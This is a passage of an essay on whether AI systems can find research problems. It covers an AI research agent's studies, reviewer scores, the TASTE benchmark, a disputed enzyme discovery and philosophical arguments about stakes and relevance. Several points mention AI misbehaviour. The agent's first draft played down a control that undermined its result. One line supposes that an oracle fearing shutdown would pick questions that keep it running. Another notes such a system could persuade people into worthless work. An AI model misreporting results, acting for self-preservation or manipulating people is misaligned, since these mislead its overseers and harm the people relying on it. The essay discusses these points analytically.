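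Fujimura attributes this partly to the model and partly to the procedure. Few technologies are recent, have free outputs and come with public records that can confirm the results, so an agent that needs all three will keep returning to the same ones. Such an agent would probably drop the question about the town's children and study the trees instead, because clinic records are private and nobody could check its judgement about the children against public facts. It could find the lead only if somebody had already tested the wells and published the results.

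The second AI model, GPT-6 Astra, made 21 to 26 criticisms in each run. These never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the procedure did not let the agent accept or reject a question based on the critic's ranking. But they changed how the agent studied the question in every run. In the study of Swiss crops, for instance, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method with the same map, which would have hidden any errors in the map. After the criticism, it used farmers' declarations instead.

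A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, reran every study and reproduced the numbers. The main problems it found were in interpretation. In the study of flooding patterns, the first draft reported that satellite data improved the matching, but scrambled satellite data had made about as much difference. The agent had planned this control itself but gave it too little weight in the summary. The final version reports that no improvement was established.

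Two other models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. The table gives their average scores out of 5.

| Quality | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Usefulness | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clarity | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| The research question itself | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, but not for the main programme of a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they also judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. The agent had chosen its questions partly for unpredictability, so its own scores were a poor guide to how predictable the answers were.

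AI models produced all these scores, and nobody has calibrated them against human decisions. Fujimura plans a separate evaluation by people. The pattern is still informative, because models from three companies all rated the work higher for correctness than for novelty or generality. Fujimura concludes that carrying out the studies was no longer the main obstacle, and that the weakest point was choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't already determined by the study's design.

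These runs arguably count as AI-originated in Tian and Narayanan's sense. The agent received only a broad area, searched for earlier work, and recorded why each question was new and important before choosing one. The procedure it followed describes how to look for a question and doesn't mention wetlands, so it can still count as broad guidance despite being 2,400 words long. A graduate student who followed a similar checklist from a supervisor would still get credit for the question.

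If that is right, a machine can already choose and state a research question without help, though it is much less clear that it can choose a good one.

### Can AI systems tell which questions are good?

Reviewers' first impressions of AI-generated research ideas were favourable. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed those ideas alongside ones from a language model without knowing which were which. Both sets covered the same mix of topics, and Si and colleagues standardised the writing style so that it wouldn't reveal the source. Reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

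A follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), compared the ideas after researchers had carried them out. According to Fujimura's summary, the advantage disappeared. An idea can look novel on paper because nobody has tried it, and the reason may be that it doesn't work.

These studies tested models that are now far out of date, and systems soon went beyond suggesting ideas. The successor to The AI Scientist wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The lesson about reviewers is less dated because it concerns people. If experts can't reliably tell from a proposal which project will turn out well, a system that imitates their ratings will learn their mistakes.

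*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgement directly by giving AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time. The paper estimated that a human would agree with those labels about 77 percent of the time, so even people with relevant knowledge often differ.

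Random guessing would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs it would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent. The best model's score is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, especially since it was the highest of several. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found that two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

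In the same month, an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A person with that much mathematical ability would very likely do better than chance at comparing research proposals. The two skills seem even less closely linked in AI systems than they were in the Chicago artists. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof within hours or days, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research project was worth doing.

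The result is limited because the proposals all concerned AI safety, where experts disagree about a great deal, and the labels record those experts' opinions rather than how the projects turned out. A model could in principle score badly because it judged better than the experts. Nothing suggests that this happened, but TASTE alone can't rule it out. The test also started from existing proposals, and the pairs may have been close in quality. A model that fails to separate two respectable proposals might still tell an important problem, such as thirty sick children, from a trivial one, such as overdue library books.

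King's view that people remain better at identifying important questions fits these results. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, and argue in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI is changing how people ask questions without replacing their intuition. However, the uses they describe include checking proofs, searching for counterexamples and proposing intermediate steps, which usually begin after somebody has a claim to work on. Still, a quick counterexample could lead a mathematician to drop a bad conjecture and ask a better question, so AI can improve the choice of questions even when people make it.

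### Who directed the search?

It is often hard to tell afterwards how much people contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes. The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

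*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

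The finding could have come about in very different ways. The agents might have picked out the enzymes from millions of sequences because something about them looked odd, which would be a good example of noticing. Or a biologist might have told them which families of genes to search and what an interesting result would look like, in which case a person had largely found the problem, though the agents did an enormous amount of work on it.

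Two groups could also have reached the same enzymes independently. They had access to similar public databases, and biologists already knew that systems like CRISPR were worth looking for. Fujimura's runs kept arriving at the same satellite data without contact with each other. Such coincidences should become more common as more people use similar models on the same public data, and each one may look like copying to whoever found the result first.

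Tian and Narayanan would require substantial evidence about the initial instructions and the later exchanges before calling a question AI-originated. For the enzymes, that means the prompts the agents received, any changes people made during the search, and the point at which somebody chose this result to announce. An agent that returns five hundred oddities and leaves a biologist to pick the exciting one has done less problem finding than an agent that returns one, but the two look the same after the announcement.

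## Whether finding a problem requires having something at stake

Fujimura's agent chose questions about trees, crops and wetlands, but it would have lost nothing if nobody had ever answered them. It had no stake in the answers, meaning that nothing could go well or badly for it depending on what they were. An argument with roots in the psychology of the 1930s suggests that such a system can't find problems at all, however good its questions become:

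1. A problem exists only for someone who wants something.
2. An oracle wants nothing.
3. So an oracle has no problems.
4. So any problem that an oracle appears to find is really a problem of its questioner.

If the argument works, more training won't enable an oracle to find problems, because it lacks a stake in them rather than skill. It would also mean that when the oracle tells the town about the lead, the town has found the problem, using the oracle as it might use a microscope. The first three steps of the argument are fairly strong, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

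### Problems as unmet wants

The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a problem arises when a living creature has a goal but doesn't know how to reach it. Newell and Simon later gave a similar definition, in which a person has a problem when he wants something and doesn't immediately know how to get it. They can't have meant to exclude machines, since they had helped write the General Problem Solver.

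The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Problem Solving* (1957) that "nothing is a problem or discovery in itself", because a problem has to puzzle and worry somebody. A chess problem means nothing to a chimpanzee, and a great master may solve it too easily to be puzzled. It is a problem only for players of about the right strength, and it stops being one once they solve it.

These definitions give different results for the town before anyone compares the cases. Each parent wants a healthy child and doesn't know how to get one, so the families already have problems by Newell and Simon's definition. But the outbreak as a whole doesn't puzzle anybody yet, so it isn't a problem by Polanyi's definition. The doctor would then have nothing to find, since the problem would come into existence only when she noticed it.

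Polanyi didn't quite believe that. He also wrote that to see a problem is to guess that something hidden is there, and that the guess can be true or false. The doctor who suspects a common cause might be wrong. The first step is therefore most plausible as the claim that a problem exists only where something can go well or badly for somebody. They need not know it, since lead harms the children even while everyone blames the school lunches.

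The definitions also require ignorance. Like the chess master, an oracle that knew everything would have no problems of its own, even if it wanted a great deal. It could still recognize other people's problems.

### Does an oracle want anything?

Some oracle designs try to make the second step true. For example, Bengio and colleagues call their predictor "disinterested". Yudkowsky, however, thinks any oracle would have to pursue goals internally.

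Agents built on language models are harder to classify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that observe, reflect and plan in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent's software uses a language model to form a plan from the agent's beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* treats such agents as the strongest candidates for wellbeing among existing AI systems. If they have wellbeing, things can go well or badly for them, so they have something at stake.

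Whether a bare language model is an agent depends partly on one's theory of agency. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that it easily qualifies if agency consists of computing with representations of the world, but hardly at all under theories that tie the mind to a body and its surroundings. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that the answer depends on choices an observer makes, such as where to draw the system's boundary. Perhaps nothing in the oracle itself cares about the children, but a system drawn to include the doctor contains someone who does.

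Still, a system that only answers questions and has no stored goals or desires plausibly wants nothing. Many designers of oracles hope to build such a system, so the rest of the argument is worth considering on the assumption that an oracle wants nothing.

### Staying alive and seeing what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious case that finding a problem requires having something at stake in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They argue that every living thing, even a bacterium, turns ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, and that no algorithm can fully do this.

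One argument begins with a distinction between small and large worlds. An algorithm works in a small world, where somebody has already fixed the symbols, the permitted operations and the test of success. The General Problem Solver, with its table of river-crossing moves, is an example. An organism lives in a large world, with no definite limit on what might matter. Before it can solve a problem, it has to pick out the few relevant things.

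According to Jaeger and colleagues, an organism can pick out what is relevant to it because it has to keep itself alive. A cell constantly makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, and it dies if this stops. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, without anyone having given it a goal. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. It isn't aware of what it is doing, but sugar is relevant to it because sugar helps it survive.

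An algorithm has no comparable stake. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system if nothing is good or bad for it. They add that a system has no reason to act if it can't perish or at least suffer damage, so someone outside an algorithm has to start it.

Jaeger and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on mortality. Suppose a program has a good rule of thumb for diagnosing stomach pain. To use it, the program must first recognise that the situation calls for it, which requires judging which features matter. Another rule could guide that judgement, but then something would have to select that rule, and so on forever. Nobody can avoid this by listing every relevant feature in advance, because what matters changes with the situation and relevant features have no property in common. They accept that an algorithm can imitate parts of the process, but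 not that it could ever capture all of it.

Polanyi similarly wrote, in an essay on the logic of tacit inference, that no rules can explain how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry. In the 1957 article he also denied that anyone can make a discovery by following definite rules, because other people could trace the steps and repeat them. By that definition no ordinary computer program could discover anything, whatever it produced. But Polanyi also described how courts decide whether an invention deserves a patent partly by how much it would reasonably have surprised people. That test doesn't depend on how the inventor worked, so anyone could apply it to a machine's output.

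The worry about an endless series of rules was a good objection to early AI. *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006) discusses an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language that has different words for a playpen and a fountain pen. A human translator knows that a box won't normally fit inside a fountain pen. A program might store the sizes of all three objects and still not identify size as the relevant fact. And if the previous sentence was about missing microfilm, the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

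In an interview with Pagondiotis, the philosopher John Haugeland called the results of a generation's work on this problem dismal. But he knew of no proof that it was unsolvable, and thought the mistake was trying to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. Today's chat models handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, with or without the microfilm. They learned which facts tend to matter from an enormous amount of text, without being given a rule about when to consider the size of a box, so they don't need an endless series of rules to pick out the relevant facts.

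Jaeger and colleagues would say that the model only imitates a sense of relevance, and that people gave it its data and its training objective. But the bacterium didn't choose its habits either. By their own account, it inherited them after countless generations of trial and error. The habit leads to sugar because bacteria with less useful habits died. Once a bacterium has the habit, its own risk of death plays no further part in finding sugar. A language model could similarly pick up good habits from the writings of people who had a lot at stake.

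An organism can also revise its goals as its situation changes, which may be an important difference. Its actions change what it can do next, and therefore what it has reason to pursue. The comparison with bacteria shows only that a system can be good at picking out what is relevant in familiar circumstances without being in danger at the time.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion that relevance can never be completely formalised to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unproved. But such a system can still prove a great deal. Gödel's result applies to the proof assistant Lean, but mathematicians could use Lean to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, even if no algorithm can recognise everything that is relevant, one may still recognise that lead in a well is relevant.

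Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, raise a related difficulty, although they are sympathetic to the idea that some thinking isn't algorithmic. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about models of physical systems. But each proof relies on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature, so the proofs establish a limit only on the models. Jaeger and colleagues face a similar gap, because showing that formal descriptions of organisms are incomplete doesn't show that organisms can do something a machine can't.

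López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept much of the same biology but distinguish organisms from machines less sharply. In *A Matter of Time*, they use the same kind of model of a cell that makes itself, and they agree that an organism's purposes come from within, while a hammer's purpose comes from its designer or user. But they treat this as one sign among several, which can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. They would also look at whether a system anticipates events and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings. On this view, the question of whether a machine is an agent could have a more detailed answer than yes or no.

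### Computers and giving a damn

Haugeland had a different reason for doubting that machines could do science: "Computers don't give a damn" (quoted in Epoché Magazine, 2023). He explained in the interview that a scientific theory rules out some possible results, so an experiment can always conflict with it. He argued that someone who didn't care about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist, because the effort to resolve them drives research. Sometimes that effort fails for so long that scientists have to consider giving up the whole theory, which he thought takes a deeper kind of commitment.

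Haugeland also thought people can decide whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse its highest-priority program. Csikszentmihalyi was thinking of the same difference when he wanted a creative program to be able to refuse a problem.

In Fujimura's study of flooding patterns, the agent's first draft played down a control that undermined its main result. This seems to illustrate Haugeland's point, because a scientist who cared about the truth should have been bothered by that. But many people with careers at stake have written similar drafts, and caring about one's career can make it harder to admit that a result is worthless. Another AI model flagged the problem, and the final version reported that the study had established no improvement.

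So a research process can respond to conflicts between theory and evidence even if nothing in the machines cares about them, but it needs a standard by which such conflicts count as errors. Here, people who wanted true results supplied that standard through the checks they set up. It is much less clear whether machines could maintain such standards indefinitely if no one cared whether the results were true.

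### Having a problem and finding one

Someone can find a problem without having it, though the fourth step of the argument assumes otherwise. A doctor can find a tumour in a patient, and an editor can find a hole in the plot of somebody else's novel, perhaps sooner if the editor dislikes the author.

Polanyi's own examples also show that people can set problems without being puzzled themselves. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler designed problems that some of his chimpanzees could solve with effort and others usually couldn't. Robert Yerkes set problems for earthworms, which solved them after about a hundred trials. Crossword editors regularly produce equally hard puzzles for their readers. Polanyi concluded that an observer can recognise something as a problem for particular individuals, even though no problem exists apart from someone who could have it. He therefore accepted the first step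 of the argument from stakes but rejected the assumption behind the fourth.

The fourth step may also attribute the problem to the wrong person. Suppose the town's librarian asks the oracle why so many books are overdue. The oracle replies that many of the late borrowers are parents of sick children, and that all of those families drink from the same well. The librarian has no children and lives on the other side of town, so the problem is the children's rather than hers. As in the story of the angel, an answer can serve the interests of people other than the one who asked.

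A defender of the argument could reply that doctors and editors have stakes of their own. The doctor wants her patient to live, or at least to keep her job. So these cases show that someone can find a problem without sharing the stake of the person who has it, but not that someone with no stakes at all could find one.

KEKADA is a better test because the surprises it detected interested biochemists but couldn't benefit or harm the program. Someone who thinks finding a problem requires a stake might credit Kulkarni and Simon, because they wrote the rule that made the program investigate surprises. But if whoever supplied the standard gets all the credit, the professor who taught the town's doctor to recognise lead poisoning should get the credit for every case the doctor finds.

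Haugeland distinguished original meaning from derivative meaning, which something has only because something else gives it that meaning. The lines on a map represent roads because people use them that way. An oracle might have derivative interests in a similar sense, and treat lead as important because lead matters to people. Derivative interests can still lead to something new, just as a traveller can use a map to find a road she didn't know existed.

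It helps to separate three claims about stakes:

- There is no problem unless something is at stake for somebody.
- Nobody can find a problem without having a stake in something.
- Nobody will go looking for a problem without having a stake in something.

It is plausible that something is a problem only if something is at stake. If the well served an abandoned house and could never harm anyone or anything, the lead in it would be a fact about chemistry, not a problem. The claim that finding a problem requires the finder to have something at stake is much weaker. The first claim supports it only if one confuses the person who has a problem with the person who finds it, and programs such as KEKADA are evidence against it.

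The claim about looking for problems is harder to judge. Polanyi thought that obsession was the main source of inventive power. He retold a story in which the physiologist Ivan Pavlov advised his students to have breakfast with their problem, take it to the laboratory and dream about it. Polanyi also described an ape that seemed to have given up on some bananas outside its cage. After playing with a companion for about ten minutes, it looked round and happened to see a stick on the cage roof. It went straight for the stick and used it to get the bananas, so it had apparently kept the problem in mind while it played.

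Scientist AI couldn't do this alone, because it has no memory between queries. But the code around it could keep a list of unsolved problems and check each new fact against them. That would reproduce some of what the ape did, although a programmer would first have to decide which problems to list.

Somebody would also have to decide how long to keep searching. A timer could have sent the "keep going" messages that Claude received during its earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but it couldn't have judged whether to continue after so many failures. Polanyi wrote that researchers have to guess whether a solution will be worth the talent, labour and money needed to find it. That depends on what somebody values, so a search probably does need someone with a stake in it. But that person can be the one paying for the search rather than the one doing it. The town council, for example, could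 set a budget and let the oracle search until the money ran out.

Giving an oracle its own stakes might not help, because they could draw its attention to the wrong problems, as storage limits may have done with Fujimura's agent. A bacterium's stakes make it good at finding sugar but don't make it care about a child's blood tests. An oracle that feared being switched off might choose questions that helped it stay on.

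### Problems that nobody has yet

A more serious limitation is that an oracle can borrow interests only from people who already have them. The town's parents wanted healthy children long before anyone suspected the well, so the oracle could use that interest to identify the lead in the water as a problem. Created problems have no such earlier interest behind them. Before Howard Garns devised Sudoku, nobody wanted to fill in its grids, so an oracle that consulted everyone's interests would have found no demand for it.

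The difficulty is greater in art, where an artist's interest can form during the work. One of the Chicago students might have put the velvet hat beside the prism for no particular reason, started to draw, and noticed that the hat made everything else look flimsy. He might then want to fix that, or perhaps exaggerate it. He couldn't have had either wish before he began, and whichever he acted on would affect what he wanted an hour later.

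Polanyi called a problem an "intellectual desire". In his account, a person takes an interest in a problem, begins to imagine solutions, and becomes more absorbed by imagining them. Jaeger and colleagues give a similar account of organisms, whose goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another. If they are right, a system that worked from a fixed record of what people like would have trouble with problems that develop this way. It might also be too conventional. For example, a system trained to please Parisian art critics in the early 1870s would probably have painted few Impressionist pictures.

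But people can start to care about a problem after a system proposes it. Most people came to Sudoku this way, by trying a grid in a newspaper and finding that the empty squares bothered them. The agent that generated problems in differential geometry may have interested mathematicians in the same way, since presumably few of them had wanted those particular answers before.

This is a good reply to the claim that a machine can only serve interests people already have. It also leaves people with a lot of work, because most proposals will interest nobody and someone has to look through them. An artist can abandon a dull idea after a few lines because it bores her, but a system that never gets bored has to predict what will bore people or keep showing them proposals.

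How often an AI system shows people its work affects who finds the problem. If a painter reacts to every line the system suggests, an interest can still form along with the work, but it forms in the painter, who has done much of the problem finding. If she sees only the finished picture, her reactions can't have guided it, though the picture might be just as good.

It can also be hard to tell whether people have discovered that they care about a problem or the system has talked them into it. An oracle that could predict which new problem people would come to love could probably also persuade them to spend years on one that wasn't worth it. Interest that lasts a few months without further encouragement is better evidence than enthusiasm at the end of a long conversation, though people can also stay obsessed with a bad problem for years.

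A human inventor has an advantage because he can use his own reactions as a first test. Garns could try a grid himself and see whether he wanted to finish it. An oracle that enjoyed nothing would have to predict whether people would want to finish it, or give them the puzzle and find out.
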